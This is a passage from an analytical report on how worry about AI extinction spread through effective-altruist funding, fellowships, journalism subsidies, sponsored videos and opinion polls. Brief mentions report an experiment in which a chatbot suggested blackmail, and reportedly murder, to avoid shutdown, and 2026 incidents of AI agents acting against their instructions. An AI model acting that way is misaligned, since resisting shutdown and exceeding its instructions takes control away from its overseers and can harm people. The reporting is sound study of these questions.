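Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. Peter Haas, who popularised the term in 1992, used it for networks of experts who share values, beliefs about a problem's causes and standards for judging evidence, and who want governments to act on their knowledge. The scientists who warned about damage to the ozone layer are a standard example. Such groups gain influence when officials face a technical problem they don't understand.

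Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, the team analysed web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

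These activities reinforce one another. Forums and career advisers bring in newcomers and give them the same things to read. Forecasts estimate how soon the danger might arrive, research turns it into problems a graduate can work on, and prizes pay outsiders to try them. Members then take the ideas into jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations. Money speeds up the process, as in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made grants across the field before FTX went bankrupt.

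The study describes well how the community sustains itself, but it shows little about how much the community changed anyone's mind. It opens with a hypothetical student who joins a reading group and ends up at an AI company, but the researchers did not follow real people before and after they joined. They also did not study rival communities, including the AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms such as discrimination. Those researchers have conferences and donors too, so it is hard to tell which of the community's practices are unusual. The study appeared in a special issue that was openly critical of the industry. Tech Policy Press quotes the issue's argument that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

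People sympathetic to the field have made a similar complaint about its isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was tiny, and one person did the coding.

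### Into the companies

One of the earliest links between the community and a major AI company was a personal introduction. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which now belongs to Google. Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI, and it began working on the dangers only in 2005. The introduction led to an investment, but it is much less clear that it changed anyone's beliefs.

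Researchers at AI companies still use terms that Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to let people correct it). This suggests that many of the field's concepts came from these institutes, but an engineer can use the terms without fearing that AI will cause human extinction.

Philanthropy was another route into AI companies. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A board seat gives a donor influence even if no one at the organisation changes their mind.

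Among AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to the AI safety and effective altruism communities. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

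Anthropic is perhaps the strongest example of these ideas shaping a company, but it is poor evidence of contagion. Its founders already feared AI and hired people who shared their fears, which is selection. Contagion would be easier to detect among the more than 5,000 people who work there now, many of whom presumably joined for the pay or the technology. A survey that followed employees from their first day could help show whether their views changed.

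Money has now begun to flow the other way, from AI companies to effective-altruist philanthropy. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, before falling towards $1 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the company's pledge covers 5% of all its shares, it would be worth about $50 billion at a $1 trillion valuation. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expected a windfall on this scale from the IPOs of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that many of Anthropic's new billionaires and multimillionaires are effective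 altruists, openly or otherwise, or are at least curious about the movement.

Nobody yet knows how much of this money will go to work on AI. Critics' totals for existing giving don't separate AI work from other causes either. Compact, a magazine hostile to the movement, puts 2025 spending by six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion, but such grantmakers also fund causes such as malaria prevention. Fortune reports that the small circle of donors Weiss-Blatt describes includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

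### Desks in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) said the report showed an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and mentioned critics who feared the fellows' focus on long-term risks would be a diversion.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the programme at the centre of the controversy. It trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in government offices. The office gets a free expert, and the fellow gets experience that can lead to a permanent job.

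The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that $2.9 million of Horizon's initial funding came from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million came in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife. Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, as well as the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. "Covertly" seems too strong, since Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, though a voter who writes to a senator has no particular reason to look them up.

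The fellows' achievements are harder to establish. Many effective altruists want to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and at least two fellows worked on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a role. National security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, along with a fellow who could help with it.

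Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has a stake. His objection is to the source of the funding, so it would apply even if every fellow were a sceptic.

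Fellows also tend to stay in policy or public service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship when it was written had done so. In the infection model, this would lengthen the period in which a fellow could pass on ideas, if the fellow held them at all.

Think tanks offer more direct evidence of influence. Jason Matheny, whom some describe as a leading figure in the EA community, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and later ran the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. In October 2023 he told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected from the White House. Heads of think tanks have reason to claim credit, but Matheny linked particular work to particular policies.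 The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that officials' ties to the Georgetown centre do not prove that the centre or its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

In Britain, a public appointment did more than any fellowship to bring concern about AI risk into government. In June 2023, the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new AI taskforce. He had warned against a race to "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* two months earlier, so his position was already known.

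### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, roughly as Horizon places them in government offices. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a three-month training course followed by nine months at a news organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell pays the fellows' salaries and that their number grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News.

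Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, which draws on public grant records. In October 2026 Tarbell announced a larger effort, pledging $10 million for journalism, according to Tani (2026) in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant under that pledge is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the US public broadcaster NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

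In October 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which is one of Tarbell's funders. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of Tarbell's funding. According to an account in Talking Biz News, OpenAI's representatives pointed out the connection, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. Readers should have been told from the start, but the omission does not make the accusations false.

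Tarbell told Semafor (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*) that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write. The technology writer Stephen Downes answers that Tarbell has already used its influence by choosing the fellows before they start work. He is right that a firewall doesn't change who was chosen. Tarbell says it selects for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI rather than for ideology, but someone who wants to spend a year reporting on AI probably thinks the subject is important.

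The fellows' published work is only limited evidence that they are spreading fear of extinction. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but most of its examples concern chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and the energy use of data centres. Reporters with no link to effective altruism regularly cover these subjects, and AI ethics researchers have often complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. The subsidy may have more influence on who gets to report at all than on what they write. NBC, for example, took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

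In May 2026 the *New York Post* went further and claimed that effective altruism had "embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms". Tarbell's 2024 and 2025 classes had only 23 fellows in total, so the Post's figure must include other years or journalists with looser ties. The article also attacked the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who has encouraged readers to give to charities recommended by GiveWell, but recommending bed nets is hardly evidence of a campaign about AI. A blogger who supports the movement replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that the number depends on how one counts, that Tarbell's role was already public, and that nobody panics about journalists who are vegetarians or Mormons. The last comparison doesn't address the complaint, which is about foundation money paying for newsroom jobs.

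Other donors pay for journalism with a different slant. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) introduces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000 to investigate AI's present effects. It accuses technology companies of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". The Pulitzer Center has also noted that these companies have long funded news organisations and training programmes, often where they faced the most regulatory pressure.

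### Renting an audience

Since 2025, AI safety groups have been paying online creators to reach the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined. But one of its paid collaborations with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

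The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar scheme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include its effects on jobs. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos about AI and work, might reach people who would never see a forum post from California, since about 70% of her audience are women, many of them in Africa and the African diaspora.

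Sponsorship doesn't guarantee that the creator agrees. Hank Green, who hosts *SciShow*, said after the paid episode that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". And presentation can matter more than the sponsor's message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, posted a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper, and it went on to draw 10 million views. (Views count exposure; whether such messages persuade anyone is a question for experiments.)

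### Contagion or ordinary advocacy?

Most of this is ordinary advocacy. The creators are broadcasters, and the fellowships pay people to do jobs they applied for. Contagion may still happen inside these programmes, for example if a fellow convinces a colleague, but the public record mostly shows who paid whom. The fellowships could provide a much better test if Horizon chose among equally qualified applicants by lottery. Researchers could then compare the later views of applicants who were placed with those of applicants who missed out, and compare offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one.

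AI companies and their investors use many of the same methods, often with more money. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes advertising campaigns worth millions and $100 million super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. One network, Leading the Future, has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By comparison, Tarbell's total income since 2022 is about $25 million. Transformer has an interest here because it is a Tarbell project and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses.

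Spending on individual races can be just as lopsided. According to *The Influence Machine*, one of Leading the Future's committees spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York politician who supports AI safety laws. The safety side had spent $602,208 in his favour, about a seventh as much. The industry's allies also have links to think tanks. Jacobin's *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the board of the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, includes a major donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia.

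Staffing is harder to compare. Horizon has fellows in only 15 of the 535 congressional offices, while companies can hire as many lobbyists as they are willing to pay for. But a fellow works for the politician and may help draft the bill, whereas a lobbyist argues a client's case from outside, so each fellow could have more influence than each lobbyist. The safety movement's donors also began funding work on extreme risks from AI when few others did, so totals for 2025 alone understate their influence.

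### Too close to the companies

The comparison with industry is also complicated because Anthropic is an AI company that funds the safety side. Public First Action, the group that spent money to support Bores, had received $20 million from Anthropic. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic over its rivals.

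Some people who fear AI worry instead that the movement is too attached to AI companies to restrain them. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, rejects the idea that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

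Anthropic answers that it has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed and giving its rivals a reason to compete on safety. Someone who fears AI could accept this argument on its merits, but it also suits people who own Anthropic shares, have friends at the company or hope for grants from its staff. If social ties carried caution into AI companies, they could also carry the companies' reasoning back into the movement, though the evidence for each is about equally thin.

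Some people with such ties have broken with Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left in 2022 and now campaigns to warn the public about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026. On the day Anthropic went public, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

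## How did AI extinction become a mainstream worry, and how much did the movement cause it?

The fellowships and sponsored videos reached a public that was already uneasy. In April 2015, 44% of US adults were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in January 2023, before the 2023 open letters on pausing AI and preventing extinction, and found that the share had risen to 55%.

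Yet only about 1% of US adults can explain what effective altruism is. Either the movement spread the worry about AI extinction through people who did not mention effective altruism, or most worried adults got the idea from somewhere else. Timing only partly helps to decide between these explanations, because several possible causes arrived within the same few months of 2023.

### One question, six readings

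Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The best series on extinction began on 3 April 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a pause. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and it has repeated the question with the same wording since. The first column of figures combines people who were very or somewhat concerned.

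| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 35% (June) |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Concern had slipped slightly when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. By the end of 2024 it was ten points below its starting level, according to a summary by the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) recorded a recovery between March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found little further change. The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the fall after 2023 is clear, the recovery is probably real, and the difference between the last two readings could easily be chance. In spring 2026 Americans were about as worried about extinction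 as they had been three years earlier.

Overall concern can stay stable while opinion shifts within political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it has gone from 45% to 44%.

Broader unease about AI jumped in 2023 and, on one measure, has hardly moved since. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) instead shows a dip like YouGov's. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

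Young adults have changed most. Among those under 30, Gallup's figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also found that their concern was still rising. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, they were the age group least worried about extinction.

### What the wording does

Whether a majority appears to worry about extinction depends heavily on the answers pollsters offer. YouGov's regular question lets people say they are "very", "somewhat", "not very" or "not at all" concerned. In July 2023, YouGov ran a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, with the options "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all". Mild sceptics who would have chosen "not very" had to pick between "somewhat" and "not at all". In this version 76% of voters were concerned, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of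 US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024). Voters differ a little from adults in general, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of about 30 points between the two polls.

Offering a middle answer makes a similar difference. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys. When Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer, 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% chose more harm and 34% chose more good. In Pew's, 37% chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the size of the gap changed with the wording.

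Roser left out polls that draw on panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. YouGov uses the kind of panel Roser excluded. If the panel's bias stays roughly constant, YouGov's series is a better guide to whether worry is rising than to how many people are worried.

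Some poll answers are hard to read as considered estimates. In early 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. About a month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. Anyone worried about AI should also be worried about "a technology", since AI is one, so we would expect the first figure to be higher. The difference is small enough to be chance.

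Predictions vary even more. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central in late 2025, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 60% said it was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% called both likely. Those beliefs are compatible, though some respondents may simply agree with dramatic predictions. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

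Estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely between polls. In March 2023, the polling firm Public First asked people to choose among six probabilities of extinction from AI within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance by 2100, and the median was 15%. The extinction statement came out between the two polls, but it is unlikely to have made Americans fifteen times as pessimistic in eleven weeks.

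People in YouGov's first poll read a message in favour of a six-month pause before answering, which could have skewed the results. It made little difference to concern about extinction. When YouGov changed some of the questions in a follow-up eight days later, support for a pause dropped from 69% to 58%, but concern about extinction stayed at 46%.

### Far down the list

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction without giving anything up. Even someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could reasonably tick "somewhat concerned", because it would be so bad.

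Most people who take the risk seriously worry more about other things. In its April 2026 poll, YouGov also asked about 15 other possible harms from AI, and every one worried more people than extinction did. The share worried ranged from 81% for deepfakes to 65% for the reinforcement of social biases, which was 20 points above extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

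Most people spend little time worrying about extinction from AI. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about negative effects of any kind from AI. Only 8% answered "a lot" or "nearly all the time", and 71% answered "only a little bit" or "not at all".

Worry about AI extinction doesn't usually decide votes either. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, and they made up more than 90% of all those who thought it likely. They may think nothing can be done, expect extinction long after their deaths, or not have meant their answer very seriously.

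People who support AI regulation need not believe that AI could cause extinction. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, asked respondents about six policies, including a compulsory emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. People supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a November 2026 poll in which 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing, and most also rejected the futures that AI companies present as success. Counting every supporter of regulation as a believer in extinction would therefore overestimate how far the idea has spread.

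### Before the letters

Many Americans were pessimistic about AI long before effective altruism existed. In 1987, 39% told a pollster that AI would do more harm than good. Monmouth, a different pollster, asked the same question later and found 42% in 2015 and 41% in January 2023.

Fear of extinction from AI was also common early on. In 2017 half of the respondents to a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. The wording probably inflated agreement, because it is easier to agree with a statement than to dispute it. Few of those who agreed were probably following the debate. In 2015, 44% were worried about AI's threat to human existence, but only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and 35% had heard nothing.

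Films are the obvious possible source of this background fear, though no survey has traced the belief to them. Science fiction has shown machines turning on their makers for generations, and someone who has seen *The Terminator* can answer a pollster's question about AI and extinction without having read any philosophy. But films are a poor explanation for the 11-point rise between 2015 and January 2023, since people had already seen most of the famous ones.

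ChatGPT, then two months old, may have contributed to that rise. By January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of products like it, and the share who had heard a lot about AI developments had nearly tripled, to 35%. But people who followed AI news closely were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. If news of AI's progress was frightening people, those who followed it closely should have been more worried, unless it also reassured some of them.

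The open letters of March and May 2023 came too late to affect the 2015 and January 2023 figures, but the movement may have influenced those figures in other ways. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the idea from rationalist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Only a small part of the public read the book, but its readers included journalists and executives, so it may also have influenced people who never read it.

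### The crowded months of 2023

The 14-point rise in Pew's survey came between December 2022 and August 2023. During that time, ChatGPT gained a mass audience, Microsoft's chatbot alarmed a newspaper columnist, OpenAI released a stronger model, and both letters appeared. Company leaders signed the second letter, so their own warnings made headlines. Pew's figures don't show how much each event contributed, and its question was about AI in daily life, not extinction.

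Polls taken between these events are a little more informative. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared on 17 May, after the pause letter but about two weeks before the extinction statement, so a majority gave the alarming answer to at least one question before the statement came out. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in April and again in early June, just after the statement, and the share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32%. That is a small rise for such heavily reported news, and other events in those seven weeks could have contributed to it.

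YouGov's table has the best sign that the letters had an effect. In spring 2023, the share of people concerned about extinction was 11 points higher than the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society. By late 2024 the gap had shrunk to two points, and the two figures are within four points of each other in every later poll. The public seems to have been unusually worried about extinction in the months when it led the news. However, the comparison uses polls two months apart, and there is no poll from before the pause letter, so it suggests but does not prove that the letters had an effect.

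YouGov had been asking Britons for six years to name the top threats to human survival when the share choosing AI suddenly rose by ten points (YouGov, 2023). YouGov linked the rise both to the arrival of programs such as ChatGPT and to the extinction statement, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

Any effect the letters had in the United States wore off. Worry fell for more than a year while AI systems kept improving, which counts against the idea that visible progress automatically produces fear. The fall also counts against the theory that the movement's money created a panic, though less than it first appears, because most of that money in those years went to elite institutions and large-scale payments to online creators began only in 2025.

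### What brought the worry back

Concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June 2025. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, so the book cannot have started the recovery. They argue that if any company or country builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the AI will kill everyone, whatever its builders intend. YouGov measured concern at 43% before publication and 45% after.

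The book probably did more to reach future campaigners than to change average public opinion. For decades, Yudkowsky and Soares had treated persuading the general public as a distraction. The book gave them a reason to appear in public and gave others a clear slogan. Soares toured with it and spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. By then, he and Yudkowsky had also explained their fears to Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices.

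Fear of losing jobs to AI has tracked fear of extinction only loosely. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, even though worry about extinction was rising by the end of that period. By spring 2026 the share was back up to 41%, but worry about extinction had risen only from 43% to 45%. Among all adults, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov's figure for extinction rose from 37% to 45% over roughly the same year, but most of that increase had come by June 2025. Pew and Gallup also recorded increases in job fears. Job fears help explain why Americans have soured on AI, but they have not moved closely enough with fear of extinction to look like its main cause.

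Warnings from executives fit the political split better. Engagious told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If such warnings had affected the wider public in the same way, they would have produced something like YouGov's pattern, in which liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. Liberals' distrust of an administration that is friendly to the industry would also have produced something like that pattern, and nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

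The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted against their instructions, came too late to explain most of these figures. According to Fortune, most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had disclosed by October dated from May or June, after YouGov's spring poll. Pew's figure in late June was only two points higher than a year before. The incidents may have contributed to the autumn's results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. But those pollsters used different questions from YouGov's, so the difference between 73% and YouGov's 45% is not evidence of a rise.

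### New carriers

The people who now spread the idea often have other quarrels with AI. Sanders has spent his career attacking unaccountable billionaires, and the idea that a few very rich men are building a machine they may not be able to control fits that story. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, describes job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms, and the concentration of power in the companies as the disease. He told Transformer that people who protest about those things may fear extinction too. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

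In Sperber's terms, listeners are rebuilding the idea, turning an argument about the goals of artificial minds into one about who gets to decide. A family whose school will soon have a data centre next door may hear the extinction argument as one more reason to distrust the company. On the right, where executives' warnings carry less weight, a candidate could campaign for an emergency switch or local control over data centres without mentioning extinction.

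The movement has limited control over what its new allies do with the idea. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 *Time* article by Yudkowsky. He became a full-time campaigner, and the Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the AI labs. He said he regretted the language.

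In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk. AI safety groups condemned the attack. Many strangers on social media cheered it, and the technology journalist Brian Merchant attributed their reaction to anger at unaccountable billionaires. The suspect and the people who cheered might all tell a pollster that they were very concerned about AI, but for different reasons.

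Campaigners disagree about whether to welcome the broader coalition. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that campaigns on everything will drop extinction when it comes to writing laws. Transformer replies that extinction already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, so campaigners may need to combine it with more popular causes to get it any attention.

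The idea has also spread to a publication that no American donor funds. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The term "intelligence explosion" is decades older than effective altruism. In a party journal, the danger becomes an argument for state control, which is far from what Sanders's supporters or the rationalists want. The essay came too late to affect any of the trends described here, but it makes it harder to treat the fear as belonging only to one Californian network.

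### Words and belief

The movement's influence is easiest to see in the language of the debate. YouGov introduced its question about the end of the human race immediately after the pause letter, alongside a question about the pause itself. Within a week of the extinction statement, YouGov and Rethink Priorities had both polled the public on its exact wording, and 55% of YouGov's respondents and 59% of Rethink Priorities' agreed with it. The movement had helped decide what pollsters asked and what newspapers could then report. It also provided many of the experts journalists called, and its writings led some readers, such as Sherman, to become spokespeople.

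It is much harder to credit the movement with the belief itself. The worry was common in 2015 and had grown by January 2023, and after both letters it faded for more than a year. The letters most likely caused a temporary rise in an existing fear. The support of professors and company founders also made that fear more respectable for people who were already uneasy about AI. This may affect how confidently they express the fear more than whether they have it.

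The movement's influence is hard to separate from that of events, though. Transformer reports that Bostrom's book was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, and other AI companies had early help from people who feared the technology. If ChatGPT would otherwise have arrived years later, the movement contributed to the product that brought AI into most people's lives. Some of the executives whose warnings now reach the public also first met the argument in the movement's writings. The movement may have influenced the public more in these ways than through open letters, but in opinion polls that influence would look like a reaction to events.

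Brandes claims that nobody would take the issue very seriously without the EA pioneers. This therefore looks wrong about the public, which was worried before it had heard of them, but more plausible about officials and company staff, whom the movement spent years trying to reach. Having a detailed argument and a list of policies, rather than just a vague fear, also makes the most difference to these people.

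## Do AI risk messages change the minds of people who hear them?

Opinion polls can't separate the effect of the movement's warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, films and the news. Researchers can isolate the effect of a warning by showing it to people chosen at random and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Some studies of AI existential-risk messages do this, but many only question the same people before and after they see the message, so something else may have changed their answers.

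### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spoke with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that chatbots may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the audience's opinions at the start and end of the evening.

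About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

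How much people moved depended on how much they already knew. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

| Had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

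Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up and none moved down. If each of those nine had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all of them moving up would be one in 512 (0.5⁹), so something about the evening probably affected their answers. The result for experts rests on two people and could easily be due to chance.

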